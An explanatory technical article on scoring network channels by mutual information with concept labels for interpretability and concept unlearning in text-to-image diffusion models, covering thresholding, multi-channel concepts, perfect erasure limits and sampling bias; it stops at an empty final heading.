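# Mutual Information as a Score for Locating Concept Neurons and Channels, and Its Use in Targeted Editing

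## How a channel is scored against a concept

Mutual information (MI) measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when the two are independent. Researchers use it as a score for finding the parts of a trained neural network that respond to a particular concept, such as "golden retriever" or the style of one painter. It is also used in concept unlearning, which means changing a model so that it stops producing or using a concept. A large model contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and an editor has to decide which of them to change. Choosing the parts that carry the concept is called localisation, and changing those parts while leaving the rest of the model's behaviour alone is called targeted editing.

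A part of the network with a high MI score predicts whether the concept is present, but it can do so without producing the concept. Changing that part therefore may not remove the concept from the model, and may also affect other things the model does.

### Channels, activations and weight rows

A layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers and puts out another list. In the simplest case the layer is a matrix $W$, and each output number is a weighted sum of the inputs. The weights for the $i$-th output stand in the $i$-th row of the matrix. A channel is one of these output coordinates, and its activation is the number it produces for a given input $s$:

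$$a_i(s) = W_{i:}\,s = \sum_j W_{ij}\,s_j$$

If the row is (0.5, −1, 2) and the input is (2, 1, 1), the activation is 1 − 1 + 2 = 2. Changing the row changes only this output of the layer, which makes the row a convenient unit to edit. But the change applies to every input, including those unrelated to the concept.

Many papers use "neuron" where others use "channel". *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines a neuron representation as any function from an input to an activation value, which is broad enough to cover both. It also gives a common practical criterion, under which a neuron represents a concept if its activation can successfully classify inputs by that concept. This criterion concerns only prediction, and MI is one way to measure how well the activation predicts the concept.

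### Where a prompt enters an image model

The editing work that uses this score deals with text-to-image diffusion models, of which Stable Diffusion is the best known. Such a model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an image is left. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) explains that these steps operate on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder turns into a picture at the end. A text encoder converts the user's prompt into vectors called embeddings, which steer the process through the denoising network's cross-attention layers.

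A cross-attention layer works with queries, keys and values. The queries come from the image in progress, one for each position in it. The keys and values come from the text, and two matrices produce them from an embedding $e$:

$$k = W_K\,e, \qquad v = W_V\,e$$

At each image position, the layer compares the query with the key of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the prompt. It converts the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one and returns the weighted average of the values. Roughly, the keys determine where in the image a word has its effect, and the values determine what it contributes there. Each row of $W_K$ or $W_V$ is one channel, as defined above. A real prompt has several tokens, so it produces several activations per channel, but the examples below treat each input as a single vector.

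*Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that the keys and values are fixed for a given prompt, while the queries vary with the state of the image, the denoising step and the layer. One matrix multiplication gives the activation of every key or value channel for an embedding, so channels can be scored without generating an image. However, such a score describes only the text signal entering the denoiser, and how the denoiser uses that signal also depends on the image being denoised.

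Editors often change the key and value matrices for a related reason. *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the editor computes a new matrix that maps the unwanted concept's embedding to the output of a substitute concept, while keeping the outputs for concepts worth preserving roughly the same. The basic method needs no further training because the new matrix is the solution to a set of linear equations.

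In *Forget Many, Forget Right*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that such an edit should not treat all rows alike. They say some weights are strongly tied to the target concepts while others mainly support unrelated content, so a uniform edit risks either leaving the concept partly in place or damaging abilities it was meant to preserve. They therefore weight the channels by MI. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) describes another selective method, which uses a mask over the cross-attention parameters that hold most of the information about the concept. Both approaches assume that some rows or parameters hold more of a concept than others, and that a score computed beforehand can identify them.

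### Entropy and mutual information

To measure a reduction in uncertainty one first needs a measure of uncertainty. Information theory, which goes back to 1948 and Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, uses entropy. (The "channel" in Shannon's theory is a communication link and has nothing to do with the channels of a network layer.) For a variable $X$ that takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, the entropy is

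$$H(X) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(x)}$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.811 bits, and a coin that always lands heads has 0 bits. Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, suggest thinking of bits as the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to determine the value. If we use natural logarithms instead of base 2, the unit is the nat, and 1 bit equals 0.693 nats.

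Conditional entropy, $H(Y \mid Z)$, is the average uncertainty that remains about $Y$ for someone who knows $Z$. Mutual information is the difference:

$$I(Z;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z)$$

For scoring a channel, $Y$ is the concept label, a yes-or-no mark that equals 1 if the input contains the concept and 0 if it does not. $Z$ is the binarised activation, which equals 1 ("on") if the channel's activation exceeds a threshold and 0 ("off") otherwise. Written out in probabilities, the same quantity is a sum of four terms, one for each combination of $z$ and $y$:

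$$I(Z;Y) = \sum_{z\in\{0,1\}}\ \sum_{y\in\{0,1\}} p(z,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(z,y)}{p(z)\,p(y)}$$

The fraction compares how often a combination occurs with how often it would occur if channel and label were independent. Its logarithm is positive for combinations that are more common than they would be under independence and negative for those that are less common. Individual terms can therefore be negative, although the whole sum never is. The logarithm for a single combination is called pointwise mutual information. Some text-classification papers call this "mutual information" too, so readers may need to check which of the two a paper computes.

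Mutual information (MI) can also be measured between variables other than a channel and a concept. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses MI as a training objective, fine-tuning a model to minimize the MI between its generated images and the text of the unwanted concept, and does not score individual channels.

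### The procedure

The version below follows Deng and colleagues, who apply it to the rows of the key and value matrices.

1. Collect inputs that contain the concept and inputs that do not. The second group are the neutral inputs. Label the first group $y = 1$ and the second $y = 0$.
2. Pass every input through the layer and record the activation $a_i(s)$ of each channel.
3. Pick a threshold $\tau_i$ for each channel, and replace each activation by $z = 1$ if it exceeds the threshold and $z = 0$ if it does not. The score depends on this choice.
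4. For each channel, count how many inputs fall into each of the four combinations of $z$ and $y$. This gives a two-by-two table of counts $n_{zy}$.
5. Divide each count by the total number of inputs $K$ to estimate $p(z,y) = n_{zy}/K$. Add along the rows and columns of the table to get $p(z)$ and $p(y)$, and put the results into the formula for MI.
6. Rank the channels by their scores. An editor can then change only the channels at the top, or let the score set how strongly the edit treats each one.

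The same set of inputs is used for every channel in a layer, and the steps after the second involve only thresholding, counting and arithmetic. Scoring requires no training or gradients (the derivatives used in training).

### A worked example

Take 100 target inputs and 100 neutral inputs, and a channel that is on for 80 of the targets and 20 of the neutrals.

| | Target ($y=1$) | Neutral ($y=0$) | Total |
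|---|---|---|---|
| On ($z=1$) | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Off ($z=0$) | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Division by 200 gives joint probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The channel is on for half of all inputs and half of all inputs are targets, so under independence every combination would have probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The four terms of the sum are:

| Combination | $p(z,y)$ | $p(z)\,p(y)$ | Ratio | $\log_2$ of ratio | Term (bits) |
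|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On, target | 0.4 | 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.678 | 0.271 |
| On, neutral | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | −1.322 | −0.132 |
| Off, target | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | −1.322 | −0.132 |
| Off, neutral | 0.4 | 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.678 | 0.271 |

They add up to 0.278 bits, or 0.193 nats.

Calculating the mutual information from entropies gives the same answer. The label alone has an entropy of 1 bit, like a fair coin. Once the channel's state is known, one of the two labels has probability 0.8, and the remaining uncertainty is 0.8 × log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) = 0.722 bits. The mutual information is the difference, 0.278 bits. Timme and Lapish use the same proportions for two linked coins that agree four times in five, but they print the conditional entropy as 0.73, slightly above the exact figure.

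A score of 0.278 may look low for a channel that allows a correct guess four times out of five. The scale is not proportional to accuracy, as a few other channels tested on the same 200 inputs would show:

| On for targets | On for neutrals | MI (bits) | MI (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.693 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.531 | 0.368 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.278 | 0.193 |
| 60 | 40 | 0.029 | 0.020 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

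(In the first row, two cells of the count table are empty, and by convention an empty cell adds nothing to the sum.) The shape of the scale makes no difference to an editor who only ranks the channels, but it matters to one who uses the score as a weight. The 80/20 channel then gets little more than a quarter of a perfect channel's weight, and the 60/40 channel gets almost none.

### Where the score comes from

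Biologists first faced this problem with nerve cells, which emit brief identical pulses called spikes. They wanted to know how much the spikes convey about what an animal sees or hears. According to *Energy efficiency of information transmission by electrically coupled neurons* (2012), MacKay and McCulloch were the first to use Shannon's theory to estimate the entropy of a spike train, in 1952. In the 1990s Strong, Koberle and colleagues, in *Entropy and Information in Neural Spike Trains*, measured the information in a motion-sensitive cell of the fly's visual system. They showed an immobilised fly a pattern of stripes that moved randomly from side to side, and divided the recording into 3-millisecond bins. The spike patterns had a total entropy of about 157 bits per second. Part of that was noise, since the cell's response varied somewhat even when the experimenters repeated exactly the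 same movement. Subtracting the entropy of this variation left about 78 bits per second of information about the stimulus, roughly half of the total. This difference, the entropy of the response minus its entropy given the stimulus, is the MI between the two. Because MI is symmetric, the entropy of the stimulus minus its entropy given the response would be the same number.

The on-off version appears in this field too. *Self-Organized Structuring of Recurrent Neuronal Networks for Reliable Information Transmission* scores each neuron by whether it fires within 2.5 milliseconds of one of five stimuli. A two-state response can carry at most 1 bit, and a neuron reaches that only if it fires in half of all cases. A neuron that always fires for one of five equally frequent stimuli and never for the others carries 0.72 bits.

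The score's other origin is feature selection in statistics and text classification, where the task is to pick, from thousands of words, the few that help sort documents into categories. In *Feature Selection and Feature Extraction for Text Categorization* (1992), Lewis used 21,450 Reuters news stories that human indexers had sorted under 135 financial topics. For each topic, he ranked all the words by the MI between the presence of the word and the assignment of the topic, and kept the top $k$. The best results came with about 10 words per topic, out of a vocabulary of 22,791. Lewis thought larger sets might have done worse because errors in estimating the probabilities do more harm when a word's link to the topic is weak. He found the intuition that words with lower scores are simply worse features "curiously hard to justify".

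A 2008 textbook from Cambridge University Press presents the same method, with the two-by-two table of counts, in its section *Mutual information*. Its example uses the word "export" and the topic "poultry" in a collection of 801,948 Reuters documents. The word occurs in 49 of the 190 poultry documents, or 26%, and in 27,652 of the others, about 3.4%. Despite this difference, the MI is only 0.00011 bits, because MI can never exceed the entropy of the label. Poultry documents are so rare that this entropy is about 0.0032 bits, compared with 1 bit for a set with equal numbers of targets and neutrals. Scores from sets with different proportions of target inputs are therefore not directly comparable.

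The textbook's companion section, *Feature selection*, gives the general algorithm, which is to score every term for a class and keep the $k$ highest. Replacing terms with channels and the class with a concept gives the ranking procedure above. However, a text classifier keeps the top-ranked terms because they help predict the class, whereas an editor alters the top-ranked channels, which also changes whatever else those rows do for the model.

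Tools for interpreting networks have adopted MI as a predictive score. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) and *ConceptTracer* (2026) both compute the MI between a neuron's activations and yes-or-no concept labels. *ConceptTracer* rescales this value to between 0 and 1 and calls it "saliency". It also measures selectivity separately, because a neuron can be strongly associated with one concept without being specialised for it.

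## What an on-off score of one channel can and cannot detect

The procedure reduces each activation to a single bit and scores each channel separately. Both simplifications discard information, and we can see how much from simple cases, without measuring a trained network.

### What binarising loses

By the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Here the source is the concept label $Y$, the signal is the activation $a$, and the processing is the comparison with a threshold that produces the on-off state $Z$. The chain rule for mutual information splits what $a$ and $Z$ together carry about $Y$ in two ways:

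$$I(a,Z;Y) = I(a;Y) + I(Z;Y \mid a) = I(Z;Y) + I(a;Y \mid Z)$$

The term $I(a;Y \mid Z)$ is the average information that the activation carries about the label for someone who already knows the state. Since the activation determines the state, $I(Z;Y \mid a)$ is zero, which leaves

$$I(a;Y) - I(Z;Y) = I(a;Y \mid Z) \ge 0$$

The loss is zero only if, among inputs in the same state, the exact activation has no bearing on the label.

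To see how large the loss can be, suppose that targets and neutrals are equally common and that the activation has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution in each class, with the same standard deviation (SD) and with means one SD apart. Communications engineers study the same set-up as a noisy line carrying one of two signal levels to a receiver that records only one bit. Koch and Lapidoth (2012), in *At Low SNR Asymmetric Quantizers Are Better*, give the formula for a threshold midway between the two levels. The channel is then on for 69.1% of targets and 30.9% of neutrals, and

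$$I(Z;Y) = 1 - H_b(0.309) = 0.109 \text{ bits}$$

where $H_b(p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability $p$. Numerical integration gives 0.161 bits for the activation itself, so binarising costs about a third of the information. As the two classes move closer together, the share that survives falls towards $2/\pi$, or 64%.

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* and *ConceptTracer* avoid this loss by computing MI from the real-valued activations. This requires estimating how a continuous quantity depends on the label, which is harder than filling in a table of four counts.

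### Where to put the threshold

The midway threshold appears to be best for two equally common classes of this kind. Koch and Lapidoth evaluated off-centre thresholds numerically and found none better. Other rules for setting the threshold can do far worse. The table shows several applied to one channel, with a mean activation of 2 for neutrals and 3 for targets and an SD of 1.

| Rule | Threshold | Targets on | Neutrals on | MI (bits) |
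|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 99.9% | 97.7% | 0.008 |
| Median or mean of all inputs | 2.5 | 69.1% | 30.9% | 0.109 |
| Top 5% of all inputs | 4.34 | 9.0% | 1.0% | 0.028 |
| Top 0.5% of all inputs | 5.34 | 0.96% | 0.04% | 0.004 |
| Threshold that maximises MI | 2.5 | 69.1% | 30.9% | 0.109 |

No channel can score high under the 0.5% rule when the classes are equally common. Even if every input above the threshold is a target, the "on" state determines the label of only one input in 200. The other 199 are split almost evenly between the classes, so the score cannot exceed about 0.005 bits.

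High thresholds are nevertheless common in work that tries to name what a neuron responds to. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) counts a neuron as on when its activation is in a chosen top fraction, because researchers usually explain neurons by their strongest examples. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) describes Network Dissection, a related method for image networks that thresholds a unit's activation map for an image and compares the result with the region that shows the concept, such as a bird's head.

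Zero is a natural threshold after a ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero, because the unit then passes something on to the next layer only when its output is positive. A channel of a linear projection such as $W_K e$ has no such dividing point. Its average activation is its row of $W_K$ multiplied by the average embedding, and this product need not be near zero.

The position of zero in a key channel makes no difference to the model. Cross-attention weights depend only on the differences between the tokens' scores. Adding a constant to one key channel for every token changes all the scores at an image position by the same amount, so the weights stay the same. In a value channel, an activation of zero means that the token contributes nothing to that channel's output. But a zero threshold would count an activation of −3 as "off", even though it changes the output as much as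 +3 does.

A median threshold adapts to each channel, but it always marks half the inputs as on. If 20 of 200 inputs are targets and a channel separates the two classes perfectly, the median marks all 20 targets and 80 neutrals as on, which scores 0.108 bits. A threshold between the classes scores 0.469 bits. The mean does not force an even split, but a single extreme input can move it far. Among 200 inputs, one activation of 1,000 raises the mean by 5.

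The midway threshold is also no longer the best choice when targets are rare and strong. If targets make up 5% of the inputs and their mean is three SDs above the neutral mean, the midway threshold gives 0.146 bits. A threshold two SDs above the neutral mean gives 0.162 bits, because fewer of the neutrals, which make up 95% of the inputs, exceed it. Koch and Lapidoth prove a limiting case of this for communication at low power, where an off-centre threshold avoids the $2/\pi$ loss if the sender transmits a very strong signal very rarely.

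No fixed rule suits every channel, so an editor may want to search for the threshold that maximises each channel's MI. Searching on the same data used to compute the score inflates the score. For example, with two targets, two neutrals and a channel unrelated to the label, all six orders of the labels by activation are equally likely. A median threshold gives 1 bit for two of these orders and 0 for the other four, an average of 0.33 bits. The best threshold for each order gives 1 bit for the same two and 0.31 for the other four, an average of 0.54. The true MI is zero. Some of the error comes from having only four inputs, but the search adds 0.21 bits to it.

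Choosing the threshold on one part of the data and scoring the channel on another removes the added error. Oikarinen and colleagues do something similar. They use one top fraction for all neurons, tune it on a random 5% of the neurons, and report results for the rest. Deng and colleagues describe their per-channel threshold only as "adaptive".

### Channels that switch off for the concept

The 80/20 channel in the worked example scores 0.278 bits. A channel with the reverse pattern, on for 20 of the 100 targets and 80 of the 100 neutrals, gets the same score because swapping the "on" and "off" rows of the count table only reorders the four terms in the sum.

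If the unit follows a ReLU and the threshold is zero, silencing it keeps it off. The 80/20 unit is usually off for neutral inputs, but its mirror image is usually off when the concept is present. An editor who plans to silence high-scoring units therefore needs to look at the counts as well as the score.

In key and value channels, however, the sign is arbitrary. Multiplying one row of $W_K$ and the matching row of the query matrix by −1 leaves every attention score unchanged. Likewise, flipping the sign of a row of $W_V$ and of the weights applied to that channel leaves the attention layer's output unchanged. MI is unaffected by these sign changes, whereas a score that depended on the sign would rate two functionally identical models differently.

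### Comparison with other association scores

MI is one of many ways to compare an activation with a label. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* treats them all as choices of a similarity function between the two. Three common alternatives are:

- Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs that are both "on" and targets, divided by the number that are at least one of these.
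- The difference in means is the average activation for targets minus the average for neutrals. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) proposes ranking neurons this way because it requires no trained classifier.
- The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a random target has a higher activation than a random neutral, with ties counting half.

The table gives all four scores for on-off channels tested on 100 targets and 100 neutrals.

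| On for targets | On for neutrals | MI (bits) | IoU | Difference in means | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 0.278 | 0.667 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 80 | 0.278 | 0.111 | −0.6 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.091 | 0.364 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.50 |

IoU separates the 80/20 channel from its mirror image, as do the other two alternatives unless the researcher ignores the sign. But on a balanced set, IoU gives 0.5 to a channel that is always on, more than it gives the selective 40/10 channel. An editor ranking channels by IoU would therefore put some always-on channels near the top, whereas MI gives them zero.

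AUC and the difference in means use real-valued activations and need no threshold, but the difference in means depends on the channel's scale, since doubling a row doubles it. Both scores also miss a channel that responds to the concept in two opposite directions. If half the targets have an activation of −1, the other half +1 and all neutrals 0, the difference in means is zero and the AUC is 0.5, even though the activation determines the label. An on-off score with a threshold of 0.5 detects part of this relation and gives 0.311 bits.

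Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 scores on neurons whose function they already knew, such as those in the last layer of a classifier. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a concept and measured, on a scale up to 1, how consistently the correct pairs ranked highest. Correlation did best at 0.877, followed by IoU at 0.814, AUC at 0.765 and the difference in means at 0.695. Continuous scores did somewhat better overall. The researchers suggest this is probably because binarising "loses valuable information" and no single threshold works well for all neurons. But AUC and the difference in means keep the raw activations and still did worse than IoU, so keeping them is not enough to make a score reliable.

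Plain MI was not among the 18. For on-off channels weakly related to the label, MI in bits is approximately the squared correlation divided by 1.39, so MI and correlation rank these channels similarly if one ignores the correlation's sign. The good result for correlation therefore indirectly supports MI to some extent, although Oikarinen and colleagues computed correlation from raw activations.

They also tested whether a score falls when the concept is too narrow or too broad. One test removed half of the concept's positive labels at random, and the other doubled their number by adding false ones. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons. IoU and correlation passed both tests. AUC and the difference in means each failed one, mainly because they perform poorly on rare concepts.

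We can work out the same tests for MI, using a neuron that is on for exactly the 1% of inputs that contain its concept. Its score is 0.081 bits with the correct labels, 0.035 with half of them missing and 0.061 with the false labels added. Both drops are well above the margin, but they shrink as the concept becomes rarer. At a frequency of 0.05%, the false labels lower the score by only about 0.001 bits.

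### Concepts that need more than one channel

A channel can score zero and still be indispensable for reading a concept. The standard example is the exclusive-or, which is true if exactly one of two conditions holds. Take 200 inputs and two channels:

| Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Targets | Neutrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 0 | 50 |
| On | Off | 50 | 0 |
| Off | On | 50 | 0 |
| Off | Off | 0 | 50 |

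Each channel is on for 50 targets and 50 neutrals, so its MI with the label is zero, but the two channels together determine the label.

A single channel's on-off score can also miss a concept that is spread across many channels as small differences. Suppose that in each of 100 channels the class means are 0.2 SDs apart and that the channels vary independently within each class. With a midway threshold, each channel is on for about 54% of targets and 46% of neutrals and scores 0.0046 bits. Summing the 100 activations increases the difference between the class means more than it increases the random variation, so the means of the sum are two SDs apart. A midway threshold on the sum gives 0.369 bits and classifies 84% of the inputs correctly.

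For keys, even the division into channels is partly arbitrary. A cross-attention layer usually has several heads, each with its own group of query and key channels, and a head's attention scores depend only on the dot products of queries with keys. Applying the same rotation to both leaves these products, and therefore the model's output, unchanged. Suppose a concept shifts one key channel by two SDs and does not shift a second, independent channel with the same variance. The two channels score 0.369 and 0 bits. After a 45-degree rotation, the concept shifts each channel by 1.41 SDs, and both score 0.205 bits. An editor would select one row before the rotation and two after it, although the model behaves identically.

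Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) explain in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that applying a nonlinearity to each neuron separately breaks this rotational symmetry, which makes a single neuron more likely to be meaningful on its own. They tested this in language models by comparing the best 50 neurons in a layer with the best 50 of a set of random combinations of neurons. The individual neurons better predicted compound words such as "social security". By contrast, they expect key, query and value vectors to represent more features than they have dimensions, so features must share channels.

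Even after a nonlinearity, some concepts had no small set of neurons that detected them well. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to false statements, and a classifier restricted to a few neurons did poorly. Its accuracy kept improving as neurons were added, up to about 1,024, where it reached 90% in the best layer. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the classifier detected signs of an unexpected completion rather than falsehood itself.

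Duplicated channels cause the opposite problem. Ten copies of the 80/20 channel each score 0.278 bits and may fill the top ten places in a ranking, yet together they carry no more information about the concept than one copy does.

### Joint and conditional mutual information

The formal remedy is to score channels together. Joint MI, $I(Z_1,Z_2;Y)$, treats the pair as one variable with four states. Conditional MI, $I(Z_2;Y \mid Z_1)$, is what the second channel adds for someone who already knows the first:

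$$I(Z_1,Z_2;Y) = I(Z_1;Y) + I(Z_2;Y \mid Z_1)$$

The third pair in the table consists of two 80/20 channels that make their errors independently within each class.

| Pair | Each alone (bits) | Together (bits) | Added by the second (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact copies | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0 |
| Independent errors | 0.278 | 0.461 | 0.182 |

Conditional MI is useful for building a classifier because it can identify redundant channels to skip, but skipping them when removing a concept could leave the concept in place. If two channels are exact copies, the second adds nothing to prediction once the first is known, but later layers can still use the second if only the first is edited. Single-channel MI is the better ranking for removal because it scores every copy of an informative channel highly.

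Joint scores also need far more data. Ten on-off channels have 1,024 joint states, so with two labels the count table has 2,048 cells, and 200 inputs would leave most cells empty. Twenty channels need about 2.1 million cells. The number of channel combinations to score also grows quickly, and a layer with 1,000 channels already contains 499,500 pairs.

For these reasons, researchers usually score neurons one by one and keep the top $k$. Gurnee and colleagues note that finding the best subset of $k$ neurons is computationally hard in general, though exact methods work for small $k$. Their methods first keep only the neurons with the largest difference in means. This makes the search feasible, but it can discard the channels of an exclusive-or pair, because each has a difference in means of zero.

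### Zero information in the whole representation

An editor who wants to remove a concept needs a stronger condition than low scores in every channel. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) defines perfect erasure as zero MI between the concept and the entire edited representation. Let $R$ be the original list of activations and $R' = f(R)$ the edited one, where the edit $f$ has access to $R$ but not to the label. Erasure is perfect if

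$$I(R';Y) = 0$$

By the data processing inequality, no later layer or classifier that works only from $R'$ can then recover the concept. The state of one channel after the edit is a function of $R'$, so by the same inequality its MI with the label cannot exceed that of $R'$. A single channel with a true MI above zero therefore shows that the erasure is incomplete. The erasure can also be incomplete when every channel has zero MI, because channels can carry the concept jointly, as in the exclusive-or pair.

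The paper also derives how much other information can survive. The chain rule gives

$$I(R';R) = I(R';Y) + I(R';R \mid Y) - I(R';Y \mid R)$$

The first term on the right is zero by the definition of perfect erasure. The last is zero because the edit uses no information about the label beyond what $R$ contains. The middle term cannot exceed $H(R \mid Y)$, the uncertainty about the representation given the label. Perfect erasure can therefore keep at most $H(R \mid Y)$ bits of information about the original representation. An edit that exceeds this limit must retain at least the excess number of bits about the concept.

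In the exclusive-or example, the two channels together have an entropy of 2 bits, of which the label accounts for 1. Fixing the second channel at "off" leaves only the first to vary, and the first is independent of the label. This erases the concept completely and keeps 1 bit, the most the bound allows. Fixing the first channel instead would work equally well. But each channel alone has zero MI with the label, so an editor relying on single-channel MI would have no reason to change either.

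These bounds rest on the idealised assumption that the set of possible representations is finite and that each representation occurs with only one value of the concept. The paper describes this as reasonable for cases such as English word embeddings, where the vocabulary is finite. Real activations from target and neutral inputs may overlap, in which case the exact limit would be different.

Many erasure methods, including linear erasers such as LEACE, ensure only that no linear classifier can detect the concept, which requires the classes to have the same mean representation. The exclusive-or pair meets that condition before any edit, since each channel is on for half of each class. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* gives a similar example with two points per class, in which a curved boundary still separates the classes after LEACE. In its experiments on synthetic data, linear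 erasers preserved much of the original information but left some information about the concept. Two earlier nonlinear methods removed the concept but also much of the other information. The paper's own method, which maps the representations of each class onto a common distribution, removed the concept and kept significantly more of the other information.

Perfect erasure is difficult to check because MI is hard to estimate for high-dimensional representations. The paper uses classifiers trained to predict the concept from the edited representation. These give only a lower bound on the MI, since a stronger classifier might succeed where they fail.

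## Sampling error and the combination of scores across concepts

An editor has to estimate MI from counts over a finite set of inputs, without knowing the true probabilities. The estimate is zero only if the channel is on for the same share of targets as of neutrals, so a chance difference in either direction raises it. For example, an unrelated channel that happens to be on for six of ten targets and four of ten neutrals scores 0.020 nats. Panzeri and Treves (1996), in *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures*, describe the problem for recordings from nerve cells, where a finite sample of unrelated stimuli and responses will "almost certainly" give a positive value.

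### The size of the bias

Let $e_{zy} = p(z)\,p(y)$ be the proportion expected in a cell of the two-by-two table under independence, and let $\delta_{zy}$ be the relative departure from it, so that $p(z,y) = e_{zy}(1+\delta_{zy})$. With natural logarithms, the estimate for small departures is

$$\hat I = \sum_{z,y} e_{zy}(1+\delta_{zy})\ln(1+\delta_{zy}) \approx \sum_{z,y} e_{zy}\,\delta_{zy} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{z,y} e_{zy}\,\delta_{zy}^2$$

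The first sum is zero because the observed and expected proportions both add up to one. The second contains only squares, so departures in opposite directions cannot cancel. Multiplying it by $2K$, where $K$ is the number of inputs, gives Pearson's chi-squared statistic, the usual test of association in a table of counts. For a two-by-two table with no real association, this statistic averages about 1, so the estimated MI averages about $1/(2K)$ nats.

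The same result follows from entropies. Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, shows that entropy computed from observed frequencies is on average too low unless the variable has only one possible value. For a variable with $m$ possible values the shortfall is about $(m-1)/(2K)$ nats. MI equals $H(Z) + H(Y) - H(Z,Y)$. The first two terms are each too low by $1/(2K)$, while the joint entropy, with four possible combinations, is too low by $3/(2K)$. Subtracting it leaves an excess of $1/(2K)$. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, gives the general formula for a table with $r$ rows and $s$ columns:

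$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{(r-1)(s-1)}{2K}$$

The bias can be larger than the true MI. In Bâ's motor insurance example, the true MI between three age classes and four claim classes is 0.0097 nats. With 100 policyholders, the bias is 0.03 nats, about three times as large.

Paninski also notes that, contrary to a common belief, estimated MI is not biased upwards for every distribution. The formula assumes that every cell of the table has a positive probability. For a channel that separates the classes perfectly, two of the four cells are always empty, and the joint entropy is too low by only $1/(2K)$. If the inputs are a random draw from both classes, the MI estimate is then too low by $1/(2K)$ on average. The upward bias mainly affects weak and unrelated channels, which make up most of a layer if only a few channels carry the concept.

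An average does not tell an editor how high an unrelated channel might score. By Wilks's theorem, a standard result on likelihood ratios, $2K\hat I$ for an unrelated channel approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. Steck (2012), in *Ranking by Dependence*, gives the corresponding standard deviation of the estimate, which for a two-by-two table is $1/(\sqrt{2}\,K)$ nats, more than the mean. The distribution has a long upper tail:

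| Inputs $K$ | Mean (nats) | One score in 20 exceeds | One in 50 exceeds | One in 1,000 exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0250 | 0.096 | 0.135 | 0.271 |
| 50 | 0.0100 | 0.038 | 0.054 | 0.108 |
| 200 | 0.0025 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.027 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.005 |

The 60/40 channel from the earlier comparison scored 0.020 nats on 200 inputs. About one in 220 unrelated channels would score at least that high by chance, so a layer of 1,000 unrelated channels would contain four or five such channels.

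### Twenty inputs and fifty concepts

With $K = 20$, an unrelated channel scores about 0.025 nats on average. If an editor tests it against 50 concepts, each with its own targets and neutrals, one of the 50 scores should exceed about 0.135 nats, and the median of the highest score is 0.152 nats. An editor who sees only the highest score could mistake this channel for a moderately good detector of one concept.

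The approximation is rough for so few inputs. Bâ simulated two-by-two tables without association and found that $2K\hat I$ averaged 1.01 with 200 inputs and 1.05 with 50, the smallest size in that simulation. For 20 inputs we can calculate the exact distribution. Take ten targets, ten neutrals and a median threshold, so that the channel is on for ten inputs in all:

| Targets on | Neutrals on | MI (nats) | Probability for an unrelated channel |
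|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 34.4% |
| 6 or 4 | 4 or 6 | 0.020 | 47.7% |
| 7 or 3 | 3 or 7 | 0.082 | 15.6% |
| 8 or 2 | 2 or 8 | 0.193 | 2.2% |
| 9 or 1 | 1 or 9 | 0.368 | 0.11% |
| 10 or 0 | 0 or 10 | 0.693 | 0.001% |

The average is 0.027 nats, close to the approximate value. But only six scores are possible, and 0.135 is not one of them. The best of 50 independent scores is at least 0.193 nats in 69% of cases. The 80/20 channel in the worked example has the same score of 0.193 nats, but that score came from 200 inputs and was far beyond chance.

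A channel's scores for 50 concepts are rarely independent, because an editor would normally use the same neutral inputs for all of them. If the channel happens to be on for unusually few of those neutrals, every concept looks different from them. Suppose an unrelated channel with a fixed threshold is on for half of all possible inputs. If it is on for five of the ten shared neutrals, its scores average 0.014 nats over the concepts. If it is on for only two, they average 0.063 nats. A split at least that uneven, in either direction, occurs for about one unrelated channel in nine. Averaging over more concepts doesn't remove this error, because it comes from the shared neutrals, but using more neutrals reduces it.

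### Corrections and tests

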